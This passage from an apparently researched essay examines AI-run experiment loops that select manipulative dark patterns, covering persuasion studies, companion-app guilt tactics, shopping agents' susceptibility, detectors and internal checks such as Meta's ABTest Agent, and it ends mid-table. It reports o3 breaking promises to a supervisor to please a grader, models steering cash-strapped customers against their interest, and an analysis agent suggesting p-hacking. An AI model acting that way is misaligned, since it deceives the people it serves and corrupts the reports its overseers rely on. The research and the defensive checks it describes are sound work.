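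Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100. In the final survey, those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term trend in the United States, which makes a small change on a 100-point scale sound large. The final survey also came only a day after the experiment ended. Anger, measured within the feed, changed by about five points in each direction, but the effect on emotions was no longer significant in the final survey.

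Neither experiment found a significant change in engagement, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial one. They are therefore weak evidence for Piccardi and colleagues' suggestion that a platform could reduce hostile posts with little loss of engagement. In the experiment that increased hostility, people marked 5.46% of posts as favourites, compared with 4.48% in the control group. In the experiment that reduced it, they marked 4.15%, compared with 4.96% in the control group. Both differences could be chance, but in each experiment the rate was roughly a fifth higher in the feed with more hostility. An experiment loop on a platform with millions of users could detect and select for a much smaller effect, and its metrics would not show the change in how people feel about their neighbours.

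## How large the harm could become

Most effects that researchers have measured on real people are small, such as a few per cent more revenue from a stock notice or two degrees less warmth towards the other political party. In 2019, two writers on AI risk argued that the same process could do far more damage.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* that an algorithm rewarded for clicks can do better by changing people so their clicks are easier to predict. He suspected that people with extreme political views are easier to predict. Later simulations, such as the one by Kasirzadeh and Evans, showed that this can happen, though the researchers had built the simulated worlds to allow it.

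In the essay *What failure looks like*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued more broadly that machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, and he feared that their ability to get what they can't measure would fall behind. For instance, it is easier to train a system to persuade someone than to help her find out what is true. He expected companies to end up making much of their profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. In his account, things get worse slowly, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

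Applied to experiment loops, this reasoning needs five premises:

1. Experiment loops will run on billions of people.
2. They will find tactics that their owners did not choose.
3. The tactics will carry over from purchases to beliefs, habits and dependence.
4. The harms will last and will fall on many people at once.
5. Correction will fail because the metrics look good.

Damage of the kind Christiano described requires all five of these assumptions to be true. If some are false, there would be less harm, but still some. Tactics that work only on purchases would still leave a great many people paying too much for things they half wanted. If companies notice and correct the harm within months, the result would be a series of scandals.

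### Reach and unplanned tactics

The premise about reach is the least doubtful. YouTube and Facebook each have billions of users. Software already proposes and tests changes on platforms of this size, although people still approve most full releases. A new reward formula for a large feed affects everyone who opens it, far more people than would see a false countdown timer on one shop's site.

There is good evidence from training that optimisation finds tactics nobody chose. A Meta chatbot learned to answer gibberish with farewells, which nobody there wanted, and a booking assistant trained by Williams and colleagues learned to talk people out of their trips without being told to. The evidence is thinner for loops that choose among finished pages. Language models add dark patterns without being asked, and a bug raised Bing's revenue, but there seems to be no published case of a live loop discovering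 a powerful manipulative tactic that marketers did not already know. Countdowns, hidden fees and teasing headlines are older than the agents. So far the loops look more likely to spread familiar tricks than to invent new ones, which makes the harm easier to recognise.

### Reward-seeking learned elsewhere

An agent could also have learned, before a shop ever uses it, to do whatever scores well. Language models learn many skills by reinforcement learning against a grader, an automated process that scores their answers. A model may learn to do the task, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second habit reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because both kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

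To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that values honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that values finishing the task. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The more the two copies' choices differ, the more the model's conduct depends on what it has learned about the grader.

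| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

These versions had received no safety training, and the strength of the trend varied from task to task. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of task. A model might reason about graders in coding work that resembles its training but not in ordinary chat. The finding may not be general, either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model does not overturn the original result, but it suggests that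 the effect depends heavily on the training run.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) suggests why such a habit might spread. It offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Pleasing the grader is such a strategy, because every training environment has a grader.

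Neither project used sales or engagement as the reward. A reward-seeking agent that ran a shop's experiments might treat the conversion rate as its grader and ignore what the owner would have wanted, but this is a guess about how the habit would carry over. In the same results, the late version of o3 broke its promise only 9% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, so an agent like this might behave well if its company scored refunds and complaints along with sales. It would have no such reason to behave well on anything the company didn't score, which is a small-scale version of the problem Christiano worries about.

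### Persuasion beyond the checkout

A tactic that sells headphones may not change a person's politics, so the claim that sales tactics carry over to other subjects needs its own evidence. AI systems can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers, in four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The AI models moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the fundraisers did. Eight hours of coaching did not close the gap for the debaters, who matched the AI only when it had to write short messages at human speed.

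Claude Opus 4.6 also raised more money than human fundraisers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a fundraiser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. The fundraisers came from a firm that had collected for the same charity for seven years.

Most of this was probably not manipulation, because the AI models persuaded people largely by giving them more reasons. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

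Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equally large persuasive effects. Participants could hardly tell them apart, as the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had made things up. Repeatedly testing scripts and keeping the most persuasive would therefore do little to favor accurate ones.

Someone has to add truthfulness as a separate requirement, and doing so seems to work. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. Models that were free to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Telling them to give only accurate information made them far worse at promoting the theories, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

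All of these participants had agreed to a conversation about the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to hidden influence. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to an ordinary chatbot, to an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation, or to a chatbot that argued covertly against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

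If the three groups were about equal in size, the standard error of a difference between two of them would be roughly 0.04 standard deviations before adjusting for people's earlier views, so the covert effect could be zero. Kalla and his co-authors conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an open debate.

That is the best evidence against carry-over, but it doesn't settle whether carry-over happens in commercial settings. The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, whereas every conversation with a shopping assistant is about buying something. People may also hold firmer views on economic policy than on which toaster to buy. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) describes an earlier shopping study in which fewer than one in four people noticed that an assistant was steering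 them towards sponsored products. An explicit "Sponsored" label did not significantly weaken the steering.

A tactic that changes opinions does not always change behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier findings that effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated. An agent that learned to sell would probably have to learn separately how to change opinions, and it could do so only if some metric rewarded it for changing them.

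### Companion apps and goodbyes

Agents that learn to increase sales could more easily move on to fostering habits and dependence than to changing political beliefs, because many companies already measure how long people stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined how six popular companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, responded to 1,200 farewells. The chatbots used an emotional tactic in about two in five cases. Some replies tried to make users feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at something they would miss, and others implied that they needed permission to go.

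The researchers then tested these tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. Manipulative replies increased engagement after people said goodbye by up to 14 times. The multiple is large partly because people normally do very little in a chat after saying goodbye. Anger and curiosity, rather than enjoyment, explained why people stayed.

This study comes closer than any of the political studies to the harm that an experiment loop could cause, since most companies count a few more minutes per session as a gain. It does not show where the tactic came from. A designer may have written it, a model may have picked it up from human conversation, or training on engagement may have reinforced it. A few more messages also do not show that users became dependent, which would take months of observation to establish.

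Participants exposed to these tactics also reported feeling manipulated and said they were more likely to leave the app. A company that selected replies by session length would tend to keep replies that use guilt, but it might drop them if it selected by how many customers it had after six months.

### How long the effects last

The effect of a persuasive conversation fades with time. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants after five to ten months, the effect of the AI models had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision to donate.

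A product that people use every day could renew the effect. Suppose that a conversation moves someone by 10 points, that 40% of any shift survives each month, and that the conversation recurs monthly with the same force. The shift just after each conversation would then approach

10 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) = 10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points,

and it would never fall below about 6.7 points between conversations. Whether the tenth conversation works as well as the first is an open question. The eight weeks of covert argument are the nearest evidence, and they added up to almost nothing.

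Other harms last even when people's minds don't change permanently. Money spent on an unwanted subscription is gone. X's ranked feed led people to follow political activists, and they kept following them after the ranked feed was turned off.

The number of people affected matters as much as the duration. Ten thousand salespeople push customers in different directions, so some of their influence cancels out, whereas a design that a platform ships to everyone pushes them all the same way. If the 1-percentage-point effect of covert argument were real, a chatbot with 100 million users could change a million answers, more than enough to decide a close election. An effect too small to matter to any one person can still matter in total, and small effects are also the hardest for an ordinary test to detect.

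### Harm that looks like success

Correction seems to depend on whether people can see the harm without looking at the metrics. Anyone could recognise the flattery in one version of GPT-4o from a single conversation, and OpenAI withdrew it within days even though its A/B test had looked good. StubHub's practice of showing fees late in the purchase also did well in a test, but the lawsuit came nine years later. A buyer could see the fee but couldn't tell what she would have chosen if she had known the full price from the start.

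Complaints are a weak substitute for good metrics because people often don't notice manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use dark patterns, such as flattery and favouring a brand. Participants could flag any message as manipulative, but 80% never flagged one that contained a dark pattern. Participants flagged flattery only 4% of the time, yet followed 77% of the recommendations that came with it.

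The experiment had no group that received the same recommendations without the tricks, so these figures do not show how much difference the tricks made. People who saw a simple warning when a dark pattern appeared followed 53.7% of the recommendations, compared with 71.7% for people who saw no warning, but they did not flag significantly more messages. Because some people resisted the steering without reporting it, a lack of reports is poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

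### Attention, competition and worn-out tactics

Sceptics reply that persuasive skill rarely limits influence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He also notes that tailoring messages to people's attitudes and demographics added little in the largest study, which counts against the fear that AI could find a perfect argument for every voter.

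The 2026 US midterm elections offer a rough test, because campaigns used AI to text voters, sometimes to persuade them (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). According to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), 1.7% of the voters whom one campaign targeted replied, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three in every thousand targeted voters. Even if each of them moved by the full 12.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, the average shift across all targeted voters would be less than 0.05 points.

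Tadepalli also points out that Republicans bought about 90% of the AI-generated adverts and then did about four points worse than the polls predicted in key races. This is weaker evidence, because so many other things affect an election that a small effect from advertising wouldn't stand out. He explicitly excludes an AI that controls a platform and manipulates its recommendations.

The most important case here is a product that already has its users' attention, such as a shop, a feed or a companion app. The difficulty of reaching people offers little protection in that case.

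The harm may be smaller if users learn to resist manipulation. In two experiments with 3,208 people, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning reduced a chatbot's influence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) showed people the chatbot's aim and exact instructions before they talked to it. This reduced its influence by an estimated 2 points or more on each of 60 political issues, while a simpler label had little effect. But *Just the Facts* (2026) found that telling people an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory did not detectably weaken its effect. Warnings therefore help in some settings, but researchers supplied all of these, and a company whose agent has found a profitable way to manipulate users has little reason to warn them.

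Tactics also lose their effect over time. Online shoppers are already skeptical of limited-time offers, and companies have tested the obvious ideas for well over a decade, which is one reason a gain of 0.05% counts as a success at YouTube. Agents might use up the remaining tricks faster without finding many more. This argument is fairly strong for checkout pages but weaker for conversation, where companies have had much less time to test and replies can differ for every user.

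Competition has a mixed record of protecting customers. It protects them from harms that they discover in time to shop elsewhere, and a rival can advertise honest prices. But a seller that shows its full price looks more expensive when listed beside sellers that don't, and StubHub stopped showing full prices after its own test. In El and Zou's simulations, competition for customers rewarded livelier, less accurate pitches.

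Together, these objections make experiment loops look unlikely, on present evidence, to change people's politics on a mass scale. They give much less reason to doubt that the loops could cause widespread overspending, or dependence among a minority who use the same app for hours a day. Those harms require neither new tactics nor lasting changes in belief, and both already improve existing metrics.

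### Agents that shop for people

Tests so far cast doubt on the hope that AI agents will protect people from manipulation by shopping for them. The argument is that software will soon do the buying, and that countdowns and guilt should not work on it because it doesn't get tired or have feelings to hurt.

In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) gave agents 700 tasks on websites, such as buying a bouquet from a shop that had already ticked the box for premium delivery. They built 600 of the tasks themselves and took 100 from copies of real sites.

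| Type of task | Dark pattern worked on agents | Dark pattern worked on people |
|---|---|---|
| All generated tasks | 60–79% | 31% |
| Copies of real sites | 55–71% | 33% |
| Generated: obstruction | 86–100% | 44% |
| Generated: claims about other customers | 60–94% | 18% |
| Generated: sneaking | 50–86% | 55% |

When the researchers removed the dark patterns from the generated tasks, the agents almost always succeeded and never ended up with the unwanted result. With dark patterns present, larger models and models that reasoned for longer tended to be more susceptible to them. Warnings in the prompt and separate guardrail models did not reliably protect the agents.

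The comparison with people is somewhat unfair, because the researchers let an agent attempt each generated task and used the result to make the trick harder to avoid. The similar rates on real sites make this less of a concern. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025. Today's models are much more capable, but that would not protect them if susceptibility does rise with capability.

In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) inserted dark patterns into 55 live websites and found that five agents and 29 people had much the same weaknesses. Both groups avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided guilt-inducing buttons and fake popularity claims more than 85% of the time.

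Popularity claims worked on most agents in DECEPTICON but on few in SusBench, most likely because the details of a claim's design matter a great deal. If so, shopping agents would be very good targets for an AI agent that runs conversion experiments. The experimenting agent could try hundreds of wordings until one worked, and a wording that works on one copy of a popular shopping agent should work on most of the others. The shopping agent's developer can protect every user with a single update, but only after someone has noticed what the agent has been buying.

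## What checks inside a company can catch

A company that runs experiments can notice manipulation more easily than its customers. It can review every variant before anyone sees it, check the results for each group of users, and read a log of what the agent did.

### Limits on what the agent may change

The simplest check is to stop the agent from proposing certain changes. Ascend's designers did this with a menu of permitted values. If an agent writes its own pages, the company has to lock particular parts of the page instead, and the experiments on real users suggest which ones. Revealing fees late, hiding information and making it hard to refuse influenced people far more than clocks or colours did. A company could therefore let only people decide when the full price appears, which boxes start out ticked, and how many steps it takes to refuse or cancel. The agent could still change the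 wording, pictures and most of the layout.

A company can also have ordinary code, rather than the agent, fill in every factual claim. The agent still decides whether to show a low-stock notice, but the code takes the number from the warehouse database and sets any countdown to end when the price changes. The company can spot a false timer by checking its own price list, while outsiders have to keep returning to the shop.

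Locks do not stop an agent from arranging true statements so that they mislead. A lock on the cancellation page also prevents the agent from shortening it. But code enforces a lock every time, whereas an agent may not always follow a prompt about human values.

The choice of model also limits what an agent will do. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models advise customers on 540 everyday decisions. They recorded which of two options each model recommended, then told it to promote the other one. In one case, an airline customer who said money was extremely tight had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to accept it.

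Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's option. Under an open instruction, the Gemini models did so in about 90% of replies, but GPT-6.1 Sol never did so in more than 2.1%. A company that picked a model like GPT-6.1 Sol might also lose some honest sales. The study did not test whether the model would promote a product that suited the customer.

### Automated screening

A screening tool inspects each draft before it goes live. Its precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and its recall is the share of real dark patterns it finds. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low.

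In *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Alse and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find design faults in a single page from its screenshots and code. They took clean, machine-written pages and had a much larger model add known faults, such as a decline link that makes the reader feel guilty. They kept a fault only if the larger model could confirm it on the finished page.

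In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) had an agent built on GPT-5 click through the steps for requesting a copy of one's own data from companies that trade in personal data, and stop before the final submission. They compared its verdicts with human ones at 100 companies. *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026) describes a crawler that takes only 2.4 seconds per page.

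| Detector | Precision | Recall | Notable weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues | 94% | 76% | One option far more prominent than another (F1 of 55%) |
| Sun and colleagues | 88% | 74% | Hidden information (recall of 40.5%) |
| *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* | 91% | 88% | Designs several clicks deep |

The figures for the small model cover 19 kinds of fault, only five of which are dark patterns. It had F1 scores of 95% or more on four of these, including guilt-inducing links and fees in tiny print. It did worse on a bright "Subscribe" button beside a nearly invisible "No thanks", which is a form of interface interference, the most common strategy in the shop audit by Chen and colleagues. The detector may therefore be weakest on the designs that language models produce most. It also inspects only single static pages, so it cannot detect that a countdown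 restarts or that a fee appears only at the checkout. No human checked the labels, and the faults were artificial.

The GPT-5 agent can follow a process across several pages, but its figures cover only the 87% of processes it completed. Across the whole study, about half of its failures came from unstable software or barriers such as CAPTCHAs. A company could avoid many of these failures on its own site.

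Asking a general-purpose model whether a page looks manipulative is not enough. When Cuvin and colleagues had a second model look for dark patterns, it was right on 32% to 71% of steps. Jiang and colleagues found that untrained judges averaged at most 62% accuracy on sales chats, where guessing would score 50%. Detectors trained on labelled replies scored 79%, or 83% if they could also read the customer's message. Worked examples also helped, raising the precision of Sun and colleagues' agent from 50% to 80%.

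The trained chat detectors did worst with the customers who most needed protection. When a customer had mentioned a weakness, such as distress or lack of money, the detectors missed 15% to 29% of exploitative replies from open models, compared with 8% to 16% when the customer had said the opposite. This may be because comforting and exploitative sentences share many words. The detectors also did worse on kinds of weakness that were missing from their training.

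A tool also finds more when it explores more of a site. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026) describes a detector that found privacy-related dark patterns on the homepages of 34% of 485 popular websites, and on 98% of the sites when it explored them more fully. But in a separate test, the detector wrongly flagged about 18% of clean pages. It examined nearly 11 pages per site, so at that error rate it would wrongly flag at least one page on about 89% of entirely clean sites. The error rate on real sites may be lower, because a manual check of 17 flagged homepages confirmed 16.

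False alarms make up a larger share of flags when manipulation is rare. The results from Sun and colleagues imply a false alarm in roughly 5% of cases where a pattern was absent. Suppose a detector with the error rates from those results screens 1,000 drafts. If 300 are manipulative, it flags about 255, and nearly nine-tenths of those flags are correct. If only 30 are manipulative, it flags about 68, and two-thirds of those are false alarms.

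Missed patterns matter more when an agent keeps trying. If a detector misses a quarter of manipulative drafts, and each miss is independent, the chance that at least one of ten such drafts gets through is about 95%. In the earlier example, a false countdown won 45% of rounds. This detector would reduce that to about 12%, which is still about six wins in a year of weekly rounds.

Mehta and colleagues suggest using their detector as a reward for training models that write pages. That would be risky because a model trained to score well on the detector could learn to produce whatever the detector misses. Filters backfired for the same reason when Williams and colleagues trained chatbots. The detector is more useful as an independent check if the agent never trains on its scores.

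### Whether people can keep up

Having a person review every variant would take fewer staff than one might expect. Sigerson and colleagues cite figures of more than 25,000 tests a year at Booking.com and about 100,000 at Microsoft. Spending 15 minutes on each of Microsoft's tests would take 25,000 hours a year, or the work of about 14 people. Spending an hour on each, enough to try the checkout and the cancellation page, would take about 56.

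Large companies could therefore afford to have someone look at every test they run today, but agents may change that. On YouTube, they raised the number of experiments at least tenfold. A similar increase at Microsoft would require about 560 reviewers if each review took an hour. Companies would then need software to choose which variants people should review.

Conversations are harder to review because each one is new. If a shopping assistant had a million conversations a day, a company would need more than 2,000 people to spend one minute on each. The company can approve the assistant's instructions in advance and read a sample of its replies, but only software can check every reply.

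Reviewers also disagree about what counts as manipulation. In the study by Sun and colleagues, agreement between two annotators rose from 0.52 to 0.74 after they discussed their disagreements, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On sales chats, Jiang and colleagues' annotators agreed much more on whether a reply pushed an option (0.90) than on whether it exploited the customer's situation (0.69). A company that wants consistent decisions therefore needs written rules with examples, and time for reviewers to compare their judgements.

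Review also achieves little if reviewers can block a variant only for technical risks, as at Kuaishou.

### Guardrails and the users an average hides

Once a test is live, guardrail metrics can reveal harm that nobody saw in the design. They add little work because companies already record most of them. But a guardrail is usually an average over all users, so it can hide serious harm to a few.

Suppose a subscription service tests a new renewal page on its customers, 5% of whom normally ask for a refund. The new page confuses 2% of customers, perhaps people who read the language poorly, and 15% of them ask for refunds. Nobody else is affected. The overall refund rate then rises only to

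0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 15% = 5.2%.

The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For a power of 80% at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

users, where p₁ and p₂ are the two refund rates and 7.85 reflects the chosen power and significance level. To detect a rise from 5% to 5.2%, the company needs about 190,000 users per version. With 12,000 per version, the guardrail would miss the harm about nine times in ten.

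Among the confused customers alone, the rise from 5% to 15% is large enough to detect with about 140 of them per version. They make up 2% of customers, so the company would need about 7,000 users per version. An ordinary shop would need many more visitors in either case, since only people who buy can ask for a refund.

| What the company compares | Refund rates | Users needed per version |
|---|---|---|
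| All users | 5% and 5.2% | 190,000 |
| A recorded group with 10% of users and half of those affected | 5% and 6% | 82,000 |
| 1,000 groups, one of which matches the affected users exactly | 5% and 15% in that group | 21,000 |
| The affected users, known in advance | 5% and 15% | 7,000 |

A company rarely knows which subgroup to check. Customer databases record age, country and device, but not whether someone is anxious, in debt or easily confused by a form. A new trick may also work on people whom no earlier trick affected.

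The number of possible groups is a smaller obstacle than it looks. If a company checked 1,000 groups at the usual significance threshold, it would get about 50 false alarms. A threshold a thousand times stricter would remove nearly all of them and only triple the number of users needed. But this works only if one of the 1,000 groups matches the affected users. If the closest recorded group is a rough match, such as an age band that includes half of the affected users, the company needs about 82,000 users.

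A company could collect better data on who is vulnerable, but this would be dangerous if it also personalises its pages, because an optimiser could use the data to show a confusing page only to the people it confuses.

A guardrail must also be able to stop a launch. *A/B Agent* treats guardrails as hard constraints when it judges a draft, but higher sales can outweigh them once live results arrive.

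### Keeping some users on the old version

Some harms take months to appear. According to Sigerson and colleagues, most tests in the industry last two weeks or less. Their workshop participants reported that a change to a social media ranking can take about a month to reach half its final effect on the number of daily users. If the effect follows an exponential curve, a two-week test would show about 27% of the final effect and a three-month test about 88%.

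Long-term holdouts can catch such effects. But the analyst has to separate how people respond to the new version today from how months of exposure have changed them. Google's search advertising team solved this problem in its work on "ad blindness", which is people's learned tendency to ignore adverts. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain the method:

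1. For about three months, one group sees the usual adverts and another sees, for example, more of them.
2. Both groups then see the same adverts.
3. If one group now clicks less than the other, the difference must come from what its members learned during the first three months.

This design gives no result until the experiment ends. The team therefore added a group drawn anew each day from a pool of people who otherwise see the usual adverts. Each day's group sees the new version for that day only. Because it sees the same thing as the long-term group that day, a difference between the two shows how much the long-term group has learned so far.

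Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that seeing poor adverts made people less willing to click on any adverts, while seeing good ones made them more willing. The relevance of the adverts and the quality of the pages they linked to drove the change. Google then cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which benefited both users and the business. A short test could easily have favoured more adverts.

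A shop could study a countdown clock in the same way by showing it to half of its customers for three months, removing it for everyone, and checking whether the customers who had seen it now buy less than the others. This would reveal lost trust only among customers who had realised that the deadline was false, because the rest would have no reason to change their behaviour.

Such studies are slow and expensive, so Google also built a model to predict long-term effects from short-term metrics. It worked for changes in the number and ranking of adverts, but the team found the effects of interface changes much harder to predict. This is a serious gap in catching dark patterns, because most of them are interface changes.

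Predictions of this kind can also be gamed. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that finds activity after seven days predicts activity after 60. If its staff then send everyone a notification every seven days, the early number rises but stops predicting the later one. An agent with the seven-day number as its target could discover this trick without understanding that the number was meant to predict later activity.

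Results from a holdout group can lead a company to reverse a decision. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the holdout group after three months. However, companies run few holdouts because they take engineering work and deny some users real improvements. Companies also tend to stop tests with very bad early results, which leaves little long-term data on bad variants. If a holdout group stays on last year's version while agents ship hundreds of changes, the comparison shows the combined effect of those changes but not which one caused the harm.

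### Asking the people who bought

A company can also ask users how much they value its service. Since 2013, Facebook has kept 0.5% of its users free of adverts without telling them. In 2022, Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used choices with real money at stake to measure how much 53,166 users would want to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. Users without adverts valued the month at $31.95 and users with adverts at $31.04, a difference that chance could explain. But users with adverts spent 9.4% less time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to how much people valued the service. Such values are hard to measure, because even with this many people the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 10% or more.

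Soon after a purchase, a shop could ask the buyer what she believes she agreed to, including the total price and the renewal date, and whether she believes the discount has ended. The company can check her answers against its records. A month later, it could ask whether she would make the same choice again.

Asking whether she felt manipulated would be less useful. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, even the warnings that changed people's choices did not significantly change their reported awareness of manipulation.

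Averaging over all buyers dilutes regret in the same way as refunds. Suppose 5,000 people buy from an honest page and 90% of them would do so again. A page with a false countdown sells to the same people and 300 more, half of whom regret it. The share who would buy again falls only from 90% to 87.7%, and the company would need about 3,000 survey answers per page to detect the drop.

The number of satisfied buyers rises from 4,500 to 4,650, so a company that made satisfied purchases its target metric would still choose the false countdown. To avoid this, it would have to count the 150 additional regretted purchases as a loss.

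Asking buyers what they understood could reveal a false countdown much faster, because nearly every buyer saw the clock, including those who would have bought anyway. If 60% of them wrongly believed the offer had ended, compared with 10% of buyers from the honest page, a few dozen answers would be enough to show the difference. The same questions would not reveal an obstructive cancellation page, because a subscriber may understand all six steps. For that page, the company should measure how many of the people who start to cancel actually finish, and ask the others why they stopped.

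Few people answer surveys, and those who do may not be typical. If an agent's score includes the answers, the agent may learn to survey people when they are in a good mood.

### Meta's ABTest Agent

The agent that analyses an experiment also needs checks, since even a good guardrail fails if the agent misreports it. Daley and colleagues describe in detail how Meta handles this. Meta's ABTest Agent answers employees' questions about experiments and can run on a schedule, for example to report each morning on how a test is going, but people still decide what to launch.

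The language model chooses which procedures to run and in what order, but ordinary code computes every number. A request for results from dates outside the experiment fails before the code computes anything. For reports that employees share or review, a template rejects any draft with an empty section or a table that the software cannot trace to an analysis, and the model must then fix the draft.

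The agent has 97 "skills", which are written instructions for combining its tools. Of these, 52 help establish whether a result is trustworthy, for instance by checking that the software assigned users properly and that no data are missing. Only 12 are for results and analysis, although these account for 45% of requests. Meta also limited the agent's reference material to documents that experts had checked, and its answers improved.

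The agent can be very useful for finding errors. When one metric behaved strangely, the agent took ten minutes to find that the system was counting it twice on days when the versions rotated. Without the agent, the investigation would have taken a day.

Having code compute every number stops the model from inventing results, but it can still choose the most flattering ones. In some sessions, the agent suggested p-hacking, or searching the data until something looks significant. For example, it recommended leaving out days with unfavourable results. Some employees encouraged this. One asked whether there was "any 7-day period" with a significant result. Another said removing a certain date would make the result significant, and asked the agent to look for valid reasons to remove it.

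Suppose a variant has no effect, and an employee checks five metrics in each of four weeks. If the 20 comparisons are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one shows a statistically significant improvement. This search would once have taken an analyst hours, which limited how often people tried it, but the agent can do it in seconds.

Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, and for cases where someone excluded data or extended a test after seeing the results. Employees may look anywhere to find a fault, but a launch decision should rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration that the team chose before the test began.

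Daley and colleagues do not report how often the agent suggested p-hacking or how much of it the audit catches. They also warn that the agent can silently fail to load a skill, which then has no effect. An instruction against p-hacking could therefore go unread without anyone noticing, which is a good reason to audit the sessions as well.

### False winners and manipulative winners

P-hacking produces false winners, which are variants that look good by chance but have no real benefit. If the company repeats the test on new users, the gain will usually disappear. Larger samples and criteria fixed in advance make false winners rarer.

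A manipulative winner does raise sales, so its gain will probably reappear in a repeat test. A larger sample even makes the company more likely to ship the design, as with the false countdown in the earlier example. StubHub's test of late fees involved millions of users and found a large effect, so auditors looking for p-hacking would have had little reason to object. To catch a manipulative winner, someone has to examine the design or measure what happens to customers after the sale. Those checks won't catch a false winner, because a page that doesn't raise sales can still be honest.

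An employee who wants to launch a variant can also p-hack the guardrails, by leaving out the day when refunds rose or by ending the analysis before most returns arrive. The launch criteria should state in advance which guardrails count, how long the company will wait for their results, and how large a loss it will accept. They should also state how many users each guardrail needs, because a test with too few users will usually show no significant change even if refunds rise.

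## What the law forbids and outside auditors can see

A company has little reason to look for manipulative pages that make it money, so internal checks depend partly on the consequences of skipping them. Legislators wrote most of the relevant laws with human designers in mind. An AI agent running experiments may propose a false countdown, test it and publish it because it increases sales, without anyone at the company intending to deceive customers or even seeing the page.

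Most of the main rules can still apply in that situation, but each has a different gap.

| Rule | Must someone intend to manipulate? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No | The harm must be significant |
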